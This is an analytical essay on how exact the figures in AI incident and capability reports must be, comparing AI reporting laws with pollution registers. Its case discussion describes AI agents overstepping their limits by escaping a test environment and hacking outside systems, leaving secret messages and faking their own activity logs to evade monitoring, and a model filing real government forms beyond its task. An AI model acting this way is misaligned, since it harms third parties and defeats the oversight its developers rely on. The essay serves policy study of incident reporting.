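# Precision Rules for AI Incident and Dangerous-Capability Reports: Thresholds, Estimates, Ranges and Audit

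## The reports, their figures and the pollutant registers

In an AI incident report, a developer or operator tells an authority about an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some rules, nearly caused it. In a capability report, a developer or outside evaluator describes what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as breaking into computer networks or planning the production of a pathogen. The most familiar capability report is the system card, a technical document that large developers publish alongside a new model. Both kinds of report include numbers, such as the number of people harmed or systems affected, the share of attempts at which a model succeeded, and the amount of computing used to train it. Many of these numbers are estimates, and some are given as ranges. Others are never reported because the event or capability fell below the threshold at which a rule requires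 a report.

There seems to be no general code for how exact the figures in AI incident and dangerous-capability reports must be. The existing rules are scattered across statutes, a voluntary code of practice, form templates and research proposals, and only some are binding. Industrial pollution reporting has a longer history. American factories have reported their yearly releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s, and the people who run that register have had to decide how to handle estimates, small amounts and round numbers.

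### An incident and a capability test

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published detailed figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It counted about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation, more than 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. All three numbers are round. A computer can count messages, but the figure of 700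 also depends on how "joining" is defined.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes a standard set of contents for mandatory reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The public may see little of this. OpenAI filed another report with the Commission about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission confirmed the filing but gave neither the date it arrived nor the article of law it was filed under.

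One example of a capability report is the system card that Anthropic published in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported the difference as an uplift of 2.53 times.

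### What a rule can do to a figure

A rule can determine whether a figure must be reported, allow an estimate instead of a count, allow a range or a rounded number, and require someone to check the result. An invented case shows how each of these provisions changes the way the same fact is reported.

Suppose a developer discovers that its medical assistant has been giving out a wrong drug dose, and its logs show that 2,437 people received the advice. The reporting threshold determines whether the authority hears about them. If the rule covers only deaths and serious injuries, and the developer knows of none, the number stays inside the company. An outsider then cannot tell this developer from one that reported nothing because its product had no fault.

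Suppose the fault ran for ninety days but the developer keeps logs for only thirty. The count of 2,437 people covers one month, so the developer multiplies it by three and reports 7,311. A rule that accepts estimates allows this figure, which is better than having nothing for the two missing months. But 7,311 looks exactly like a count. Readers would know that the developer assumed steady use only if the report included a note on the method, known in pollution registers as the basis of estimate.

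Under a rule that accepts ranges, the figure might become "1,000 to 10,000". For this one event, the range fairly describes what the developer knows, perhaps more fairly than the four-digit figure does. Ranges become a problem when reports are added together, because ten reports in that band could mean anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 people.

A required check is the only one of these treatments that directly addresses whether the number is right. An auditor could recount the logs or test the assumption about steady use against billing records. But an auditor who examines only the filed reports will miss any that should have been filed but weren't.

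### Digits, magnitudes and intervals

Significant figures are the digits of a number that carry information about its size. The number 2.4 million has two and 7,311 has four. The number 0.0042 also has two, because the zeros in front only place the decimal point. Zeros at the end are ambiguous. A reader of "1,200 agents" can't tell whether somebody counted exactly 1,200 or rounded from 1,237. Writing 1.2 × 10³ shows that only two digits are significant.

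An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. People state training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in powers of ten because the amounts vary so widely. A run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 4 × 10²⁵. An estimate that is "right to within an order of magnitude" may be up to ten times too high or too low, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

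A confidence interval is a range of values consistent with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If a model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts at breaking into a test network, its observed success rate is 30%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. With 600 successes in 2,000 attempts, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 28% to 32%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the results, not for differences between the test network and a real one.

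Precision is how finely someone states a number, and accuracy is how close the number is to the truth. If a factory reports releasing 2,430 pounds of a solvent but really released 4,860, its figure has at least three significant digits but is only half the true amount. Rounding it to 2,400 would make it less precise but no more accurate.

Anthropic gives an uplift ratio of 2.53, to three digits, although each of the scores behind it has a margin of 13 points. If both scores were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 50 divided by 38, or about 1.3, or as high as 76 divided by 12, or about 6.3. Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, so this range overstates the spread. Even so, the third digit of 2.53 is meaningless and the second means little.

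### Who must report, and since when

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause widespread damage. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which are AI products used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or built into regulated goods. In the United States, individual states set the rules.

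| Regime | Who reports incidents | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers of such models that signed it; voluntary | AI Office | Published 10 July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority; for some systems the AI Office | 2 August 2026 on paper; the high-risk rules follow on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
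| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, writes that California's SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks and that its purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Sloppy figures would defeat that purpose even if every developer filed on time. New York also adopted California's definition of a reportable incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

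Many of the more detailed European rules about figures are in the Code of Practice. Article 55 is law, but the Code is a voluntary document that providers may sign and then cite as evidence that they comply. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the Council of the European Union says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission has also issued a form for Article 55 reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the form to 4 November 2025 and matches its fields to Commitment 9 of the Code, which covers serious incidents.

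Article 73 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules but not Article 73. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the postponed provisions as Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter.

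However, Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to say which providers Article 73 binds. The same amendments also exempt systems that are on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards or they are intended for public authorities. Providers of those public-authority systems have until August 2030 to comply. On a plain reading, then, the reporting duty is in force but binds almost nobody before December 2027. The Commission could take a different view in its guidance.

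The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice of 26 September 2025, offered draft guidance on Article 73 and a draft reporting form. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide updated after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, lists the final guidance as still unpublished. The guidance will not help the largest model developers much, because the draft leaves out the duties under Article 55, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

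There is also some doubt about who will receive the reports. The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), begins with the name of the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that several member states have yet to appoint theirs. Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both the model and the system built on it will in most cases report instead to the AI Office, which then passes the information to the national authority.

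### The two registers

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) grew out of the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when a pesticide plant in India leaked methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people who had little idea what the plant held. A smaller leak followed in 1985 at a related plant in West Virginia. The next year the US Congress created the register in a section of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Industrial facilities in listed sectors report each year how much of each listed chemical they released to air, water and land or sent elsewhere as waste. The first reports covered 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency collects the forms and publishes the data for each facility.

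Europe built its register later, through an international treaty, the protocol on pollutant registers signed in Kyiv in 2003. An EU regulation put the treaty into effect in 2006, and the first data in the European Pollutant Release and Transfer Register (E-PRTR) covered 2007. Operators report their figures to their national authority, which sends them on to be published at European level. In 2024 the EU adopted a successor, the Industrial Emissions Portal.

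Both registers exist to inform the public. They don't limit pollution, and a facility can report an enormous release while complying with its permit. In both, each facility calculates and reports its own releases, often without having measured them.

### How far the comparison holds

AI developers are in the same position, since they hold the logs, run most of the tests and may be embarrassed by a high number. This is the main reason to look at pollution, though it isn't the usual choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws lessons for AI from nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, but not from pollutant registers. That makes sense for a paper about who should report what to whom. The systems it studies mostly record events, whereas a pollutant register records quantities year after year,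 so its rules have had to deal with estimates, cut-offs and rounding, which an accident log can often avoid.

The comparison with pollutant registers is weakest on the unit of measurement. A pound of lead is the same everywhere and pounds can be added up, but AI incidents have no clear boundaries. Sidhu and colleagues list the questions that nobody has settled: when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeat of the same failure is a second incident, and how to count harm that one model spreads thinly over many people or many separate deployments. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system and one occurrence. Their counterexample is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement, which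 makes it unclear how many incidents occurred and whose they were.

Events can still be workable units, though. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Estimating that share requires broad agreement on what counts as a collision. Some AI incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, may prove as easy to count, but a chatbot's slow effect on its users' mental health will not.

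A second difference is how much the reporting company can see. A factory's releases leave through its own chimneys, pipes and waste trucks, so the operator can at least calculate them from what came in and what went out. Harm from an AI system often happens on somebody else's premises, so a developer can honestly report a figure that is far too low. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases. They add that providers may be unable to detect diffuse harms at all unless those affected come forward.

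The pollutant registers have a fixed unit because they measure mass instead of harm. A pound of one listed chemical may be far more poisonous than a pound of another, but each adds the same amount to the total. An AI authority that required a fixed unit, such as the number of accounts affected, would also get consistent figures that don't measure harm.

Capability figures fit the comparison with pollutant registers even less well, because a success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. The rate changes with the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. The closest parallel in pollution control is a laboratory instrument with its own detection limit, the smallest amount it can distinguish from zero.

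The registers also publish their data by facility, so outsiders can compare a plant's reported figure with measurements of the air around it. By contrast, the Commission would not even say when it received OpenAI's filing about the German wiki.

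## Thresholds that decide what is reported

A reporting trigger is a quantity that a company must check against a cut-off. In June 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration amended its order on automated-vehicle crashes so that companies must report a minor crash only if it causes more than $1,000 of property damage. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car, the company must report the crash if the repair costs $1,300, but not if it costs $700.

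The regulator also receives no report from a company whose cars had no crashes, or from one that concealed a reportable crash. But a company can at least find out the repair bill, and an inspector can check it. The thresholds in the AI laws mostly depend on harm to people, which a developer often has no way of seeing.

Some thresholds determine who has to report incidents at all. The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations does not have to report incidents to the state, whatever the model does. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the same law that their models might pose catastrophic risks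 in future.

### What the AI laws test

A covered developer in California must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds of incident, two of which mention a model's control or its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model produces.

| Incident | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Weights accessed, altered or taken | Someone does this without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results |
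| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

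A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

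Thirty deaths and 25 serious injuries would together meet the threshold, because the law counts people killed or seriously injured toward one total, which must be more than 50. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* gives the figure as "50 or more deaths", which includes exactly 50 and omits serious injuries. The casualties must also come from one incident, so a model fault that seriously injured 60 people on 60 separate occasions would not count as a catastrophic risk.

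These large numbers apply to only part of the definition. If a developer loses control of a model or its weights are stolen, a single injury is enough, even a minor one. But if nobody is known to have been hurt, the provision on stolen weights does not require a report, however dangerous the model is.

Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or $1 billion in damage, and that the final version uses California's definition. California's own bill had once set catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to its Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The earlier New York bill also covered models that acted without a user's request, escaped or slipped out of human control. A spokesman for the bill's author said that it "could also include events that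 haven't yet led to harm", in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Although the final version has a lower casualty threshold, it probably sets a higher bar for reporting a model that escapes and hurts nobody.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas California's catastrophic-harm provision requires more than 50 casualties. But the harm must have happened, and the developer has to decide what "serious" means.

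### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark. In the reported remark, Snow did not identify which requirement was not met, but most of the explanation is in the statute. Without a death or injury, the provisions on weights and loss of control do not apply, and the known damage from the breach was far below $1 billion.

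The provision on deception is harder to dismiss. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, and faking a log is a deceptive way to get around monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in this provision and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI built its test to measure how well models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore described the exclusion too broadly in July when it said the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

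If the exclusion does not apply, the remaining question is whether the faked logs demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law provides no measure for this, and the developer has to judge it first because others may not know that the event happened. California's reading of the law is reasonable, but the text allows others. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) reached a similar view, that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the California, New York or Illinois laws.

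It is also unclear whether European rules required OpenAI to report the breach. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta doubt that a report was required, since the breach caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though only in non-binding guidance. A developer more reluctant to disclose might have read the same definition and concluded that it had nothing to report.

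Where no reporting duty applies, the company decides what to tell officials and when. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, waited a month, and then emailed the government at a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In California, the public knows about the Hugging Face breach mainly from OpenAI's account and from outside investigators, who agreed to limits on what they would examine.

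KQED warned in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had similar incidents even though they had not disclosed any. Meta has since disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The same lack of reports will affect California's statistics. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If Snow's reading is right, that report could show no incidents for a period in which AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is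 actually complying with SB 53". A count of zero wouldn't show whether companies are complying, because they may have had no incidents to report or may have failed to report them.

### Proposals for a wider trigger

Most proposals for change would remove the requirement that somebody has already been hurt. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In California, the change on near misses would make more difference than the change on internal use, because SB 53 already covers internal use and requires the reporting form to ask whether an incident was associated with it. A breakout during a test can therefore qualify today, but only if it injures someone.

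Near misses need their own definition, or every odd output might count as one. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offered a definition in their voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event caused primarily by an adversary who tricked the agent is not a control incident. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

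*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. It does not seem to qualify as any kind of incident under SB 53, because nobody was harmed and a catastrophe became no more likely.

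California may expand the list of events that companies must report. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to it. The resulting document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November and has no legal force until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the document recommends more incident reporting and a shorter deadline, cut from 15 days to 48 hours. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, says he will work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed a stricter bill in 2024, now also want SB 53 strengthened. How lawmakers define a reportable event will matter more than the deadline,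 because the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

The main objection to a wider trigger is the workload. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Sidhu and colleagues describe this problem inside companies, where automated monitors raise so many alerts that people must spend much of their time sorting real incidents from false ones. A near-miss rule could pass some of that work to the state. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

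Hoefer gives a further reason for companies to resist. A candid report may show exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor could use all of it. To address this, GovAI proposes piloting safe-harbour arrangements, which would give companies some protection when they report early and frankly.

The workload argument is strong against a rule that covers every deviation by every agent, but much weaker against a rule for cases in which a model gets into another company's systems. Each extra report of that kind would add little work for the state compared with what it might learn. The word "significant" in the federal definition is meant to exclude small cases, but the developer still judges what is significant, much as it now judges what is serious under the EU Act.

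### A trial on ten incidents

Much of the argument over triggers starts from the Hugging Face breach. Before the breach, Gomez, Harré and colleagues had completed a broader test, reported in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They developed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, drawing on AI law and on older reporting systems in fields such as public health, finance and aviation. They started with 27 candidate questions, kept eight, and applied the criteria to ten documented incidents.

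The eight criteria form a flowchart. It first excludes incidents that AI did not help to cause and those in certain domains, such as military use. Help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of developer control leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm is known. For other incidents, the assessor asks whether earlier ones share the same root cause, how severe the harm is on a scale up to level 5, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be undone, and whether the event was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. For each incident, the researchers recorded which step would have triggered escalation and on what evidence. They then varied some of the facts to see when the result would change.

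Five of the ten incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, because the event was distinct and the AI's part in it was clear. A database left open by Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, was rated "alert" as a near miss because outsiders had reached 1.5 million access tokens but little harm had followed. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

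Harms that accumulate were the hardest to handle. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image on its own might rate level 2 or 3 for severity, but the researchers rated the images together at 4 or 5. The case met their criteria only because those criteria allow related incidents to be assessed together. SB 53 has no such provision, and the researchers found that the EU Act mentions harm spreading at scale but provides no way to detect the pattern. European financial firms, by contrast, must combine computer incidents that share a root cause when they decide whether to report.

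Gomez and colleagues also explain why a trigger based on harm can fail even when a developer is honest. Suppose a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon. The developer can find the conversation in its logs but cannot see what the user does next. A hospital may later see the patients without knowing about the conversation. Neither has enough information to tell that the threshold has been crossed. Public health avoids this problem for the worst diseases. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

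The study criticises both vague and exact cut-offs. The EU Act gives developers no measurable standard for "serious harm to a person's health". California's figures are clear but very high, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below them. The EU's rules for financial firms use several moderate cut-offs, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours' duration and €100,000 in losses.

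Some harms are ongoing and have no clear start that could trigger a report. According to the study, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Treating this as an incident would trigger a report every week, but excluding it would leave out one of the larger harms on the list. The researchers suggest borrowing from banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer would report when the rate rose unusually, which requires agreement on what to count and enough past data to establish the normal rate.

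The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers chose only ten incidents, and other assessors might have scored them differently. They tested their own criteria and compared them with the text of the laws, so the study does not measure how many real incidents SB 53 or the EU Act would miss. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's own descriptors, and their escalation rested on a judgement about the combined harm. The paper also misquotes SB 53 by adding property damage to the harms that make a theft of weights reportable. The enacted text lists only death or bodily injury, which slightly strengthens the researchers' point about waiting for harm.

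### Pounds and kilograms

The pollutant registers set their cut-offs in quantities of chemicals, so a facility can decide whether to report without knowing whether anyone was harmed. In the US register, the TRI, a facility in a listed sector with the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees must file if it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical during the year, or "otherwise used" more than 10,000 pounds. "Otherwise used" covers chemicals such as a solvent for cleaning parts that doesn't end up in the product.

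Congress set the reporting threshold for manufacturing and processing at 75,000 pounds for 1987, 50,000 for 1988 and 25,000 from 1989. Each reduction brought in plants that were already polluting, so reported releases could rise over those years even if no plant released more.

Far lower thresholds apply to chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The threshold is 100 or 10 pounds, depending on the chemical, and 0.1 gram for dioxins, which are toxic by-products of burning. If the threshold were 25,000 pounds, almost every release of a substance that does damage in tiny amounts would go unreported. The lower thresholds take severity into account, although they are still based only on weight.

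These American thresholds measure how much of a chemical a plant handles, not how much it releases. Releases matter only once the plant has crossed a threshold. A plant that processes 24,000 pounds of a solvent and lets half of it evaporate files nothing, while one that processes 26,000 pounds must report even if it loses almost none. The advantage of this test is that purchase and stock records will usually show whether a plant is covered.

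The European register tests the release itself, with a separate threshold for each pollutant and for each place it goes.

| Chemical | TRI: amount handled in a year | European register: amount released in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 25,000 lb made or processed; 10,000 lb otherwise used | 1,000 kg (about 2,200 lb) to air |
| Lead | 100 lb | 200 kg (about 440 lb) to air; 20 kg (about 44 lb) to water |
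| Mercury | 10 lb | 10 kg (about 22 lb) to air; 1 kg (about 2.2 lb) to water |
| Dioxins | 0.1 g | 0.1 g to air, weighted by toxicity |

The European test is closer to what the public wants to know, but it is harder to apply. An operator has to work out its releases before it can tell whether it must report them, and if the estimate has a wide margin of error, the threshold may fall within it. AI developers face a similar choice. A trigger based on what the model did, such as leaving its test environment, resembles the American test because the developer can check its own records. A trigger based on injuries is closer to the European test, but the developer may have no sound way to estimate injuries.

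### When a report disappears

Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a cleaning solvent in one year and 3,000 pounds of it evaporate. The plant is over the 10,000-pound threshold, so it reports the 3,000 pounds to the TRI. The next year it uses 9,800 pounds, about 6% less. If the same share evaporates, it releases about 2,830 pounds, roughly 170 fewer than before. But the plant is now below the threshold and files no report, so its releases recorded in the TRI fall from 3,000 pounds to zero.

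If the only other plant in the county releases a steady 7,000 pounds, the county's reported total drops 30%, from 10,000 pounds to 7,000, even though the air has improved by less than 2%. Conversely, a plant whose use grows from 9,800 pounds to 10,400 looks like a large new source of pollution.

Bennear measured how much this might matter in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), a study of TRI data from Massachusetts. State law there requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use, as well as how much they release, so a researcher can see how close a plant was to the threshold before it stopped reporting. The federal data alone show only that a plant reported one year and not the next, which could equally mean that it had closed or stopped using the chemical.

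She found that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants dropping below the reporting thresholds. This is an upper estimate, because those plants stopped reporting their releases and some of them may have cut their pollution sharply. The finding covers one state and doesn't show that any plant dropped below a threshold on purpose. Still, even half of that effect would badly distort a study that used the register to judge whether an environmental policy had worked.

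An AI authority that counts reported incidents would have the same problem. If developers got better at stopping runaway agents just before they injured anyone, California's count would fall even if the number of escapes stayed the same. The lower count would reflect progress in preventing injuries, but it would not measure how well developers control their models.

In England's Pollution Inventory, the Environment Agency's national register, an operator whose release of a substance is under the threshold writes "below reporting threshold" instead of a number. There is a separate entry for a substance that the operator doesn't release at all. Readers can therefore distinguish a small release from none, and both from a missing form. They can also calculate an upper limit on the unknown amount. If 40 plants report that they are below a threshold of 1,000 kilograms, together they released less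 than 40,000 kilograms.

The method depends on the agency knowing who must file a form, and it knows because operators hold permits. An AI authority would need a similar list of developers, and each developer would have to report regularly whether it had any escapes, thefts of weights or acts of deception that fell below the threshold. California already has part of this system. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Adding a line for incidents below the threshold would take developers little extra work, and it would have given the state a routine way to learn of the Hugging Face breach even under Snow's reading of the law.

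## Exemptions and short forms for small amounts

American pollution law reduces reporting for small amounts in two ways. Under the de minimis exemption, a plant can ignore a chemical that makes up only a tiny share of a mixture. On a short form called Form A, the plant names a chemical but gives no quantity. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed the terms of both, and Congress once reversed one of these changes.

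### Less than one per cent of a mixture

*Exemptions*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets the cut-off at 1% of the mixture, or 0.1% if the chemical is a carcinogen. Below that level, the plant leaves the chemical out of both the total it compares with a reporting threshold and the releases it reports.

To use the exemption, a plant manager checks that the chemical isn't on a list of "chemicals of special concern", which almost never qualify, and then looks up its concentration, usually on the supplier's safety data sheet. If the concentration stays below the cut-off the whole time the mixture is on site, the plant leaves the chemical out of both sums. If it reaches the cut-off, the plant must count the chemical from that point on, even if the concentration later falls. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) gives the example of a factory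 that buys toluene containing a little chlorobenzene and distils it until the chlorobenzene passes 1%. The factory counts the chlorobenzene from then on, but not the vapour that escaped from its storage tanks before that.

The exemption mostly covers chemicals that a plant buys. A plant that makes formaldehyde as a by-product and burns it off must count it at any concentration, and diluting waste to below 1% does not qualify it for the exemption.

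Because the cut-off is a share of the mixture, the amount it exempts grows with the volume a plant handles. Suppose a large plant uses 10 million pounds of a cleaning fluid in a year, and the fluid is 0.9% toluene, which isn't classed as a carcinogen. The plant uses 90,000 pounds of toluene, nine times the 10,000-pound threshold for this kind of use, but reports none of it, even if it all evaporates. A smaller plant nearby uses 600,000 pounds of a fluid that is 2% toluene, or 12,000 pounds, and has to report. The register for the area will show the smaller plant but not the larger one. If the large plant's supplier then raised the toluene content from 0.9% to 1%, the plant's reported releases could rise from zero to 100,000 pounds.

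The number of decimal places on a data sheet can affect whether a plant has to report. EPA gives two almost identical examples in which a facility processes 8 million pounds of a mixture containing manganese. One data sheet lists the concentration as 0.25% to 1.25%, the other as 0.2% to 1.2%. In both cases the facility assumes that concentrations are spread evenly across the range and counts only the part at or above 1%.

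With two decimal places on its data sheet, a facility treats the exempt part as ending at 0.99%. It therefore counts 26% of the mixture, at an average concentration of 1.125%, and calculates 23,400 pounds of manganese. With one decimal place, the exempt part ends at 0.9%, so the other facility counts 30% of its mixture at an average of 1.1% and calculates 26,400 pounds. Because the threshold is 25,000 pounds, only the facility with the less precise data sheet has to report, although its mixture contains slightly less manganese. If both calculations used exactly 1% as the dividing line, the results would be 22,500 and 17,600 pounds, and neither facility would have to report.

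The main argument for the exemption is cost. The two cut-offs match US workplace-safety rules, which generally don't require a supplier to list an ingredient below those levels, so without the exemption plants would have to press their suppliers for figures or test the mixtures themselves. The argument is reasonable when the volumes are small, but a plant that uses 10 million pounds of a fluid can afford a laboratory test.

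### A form without figures

A facility over a reporting threshold for a chemical normally files Form R, which lists how much of the chemical went into the air, water and ground, and how much was recycled, treated, burned for energy or sent elsewhere. The facility may file Form A instead if those amounts total 500 pounds or less for the year and it handled no more than 1 million pounds of the chemical. Form A identifies the facility and the chemical but gives no quantities.

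The public can infer from a Form A that the facility handles the chemical in reportable amounts and released between 0 and 500 pounds. They can't tell whether 400 pounds went into a river or 4 pounds went to a recycler, or whether the amount doubled since last year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that EPA enters the midpoint, 250 pounds, when it needs a number for its database. If 40 plants file Form A for the same chemical, the database shows 10,000 pounds, but the actual total could be anywhere from 0 to 20,000.

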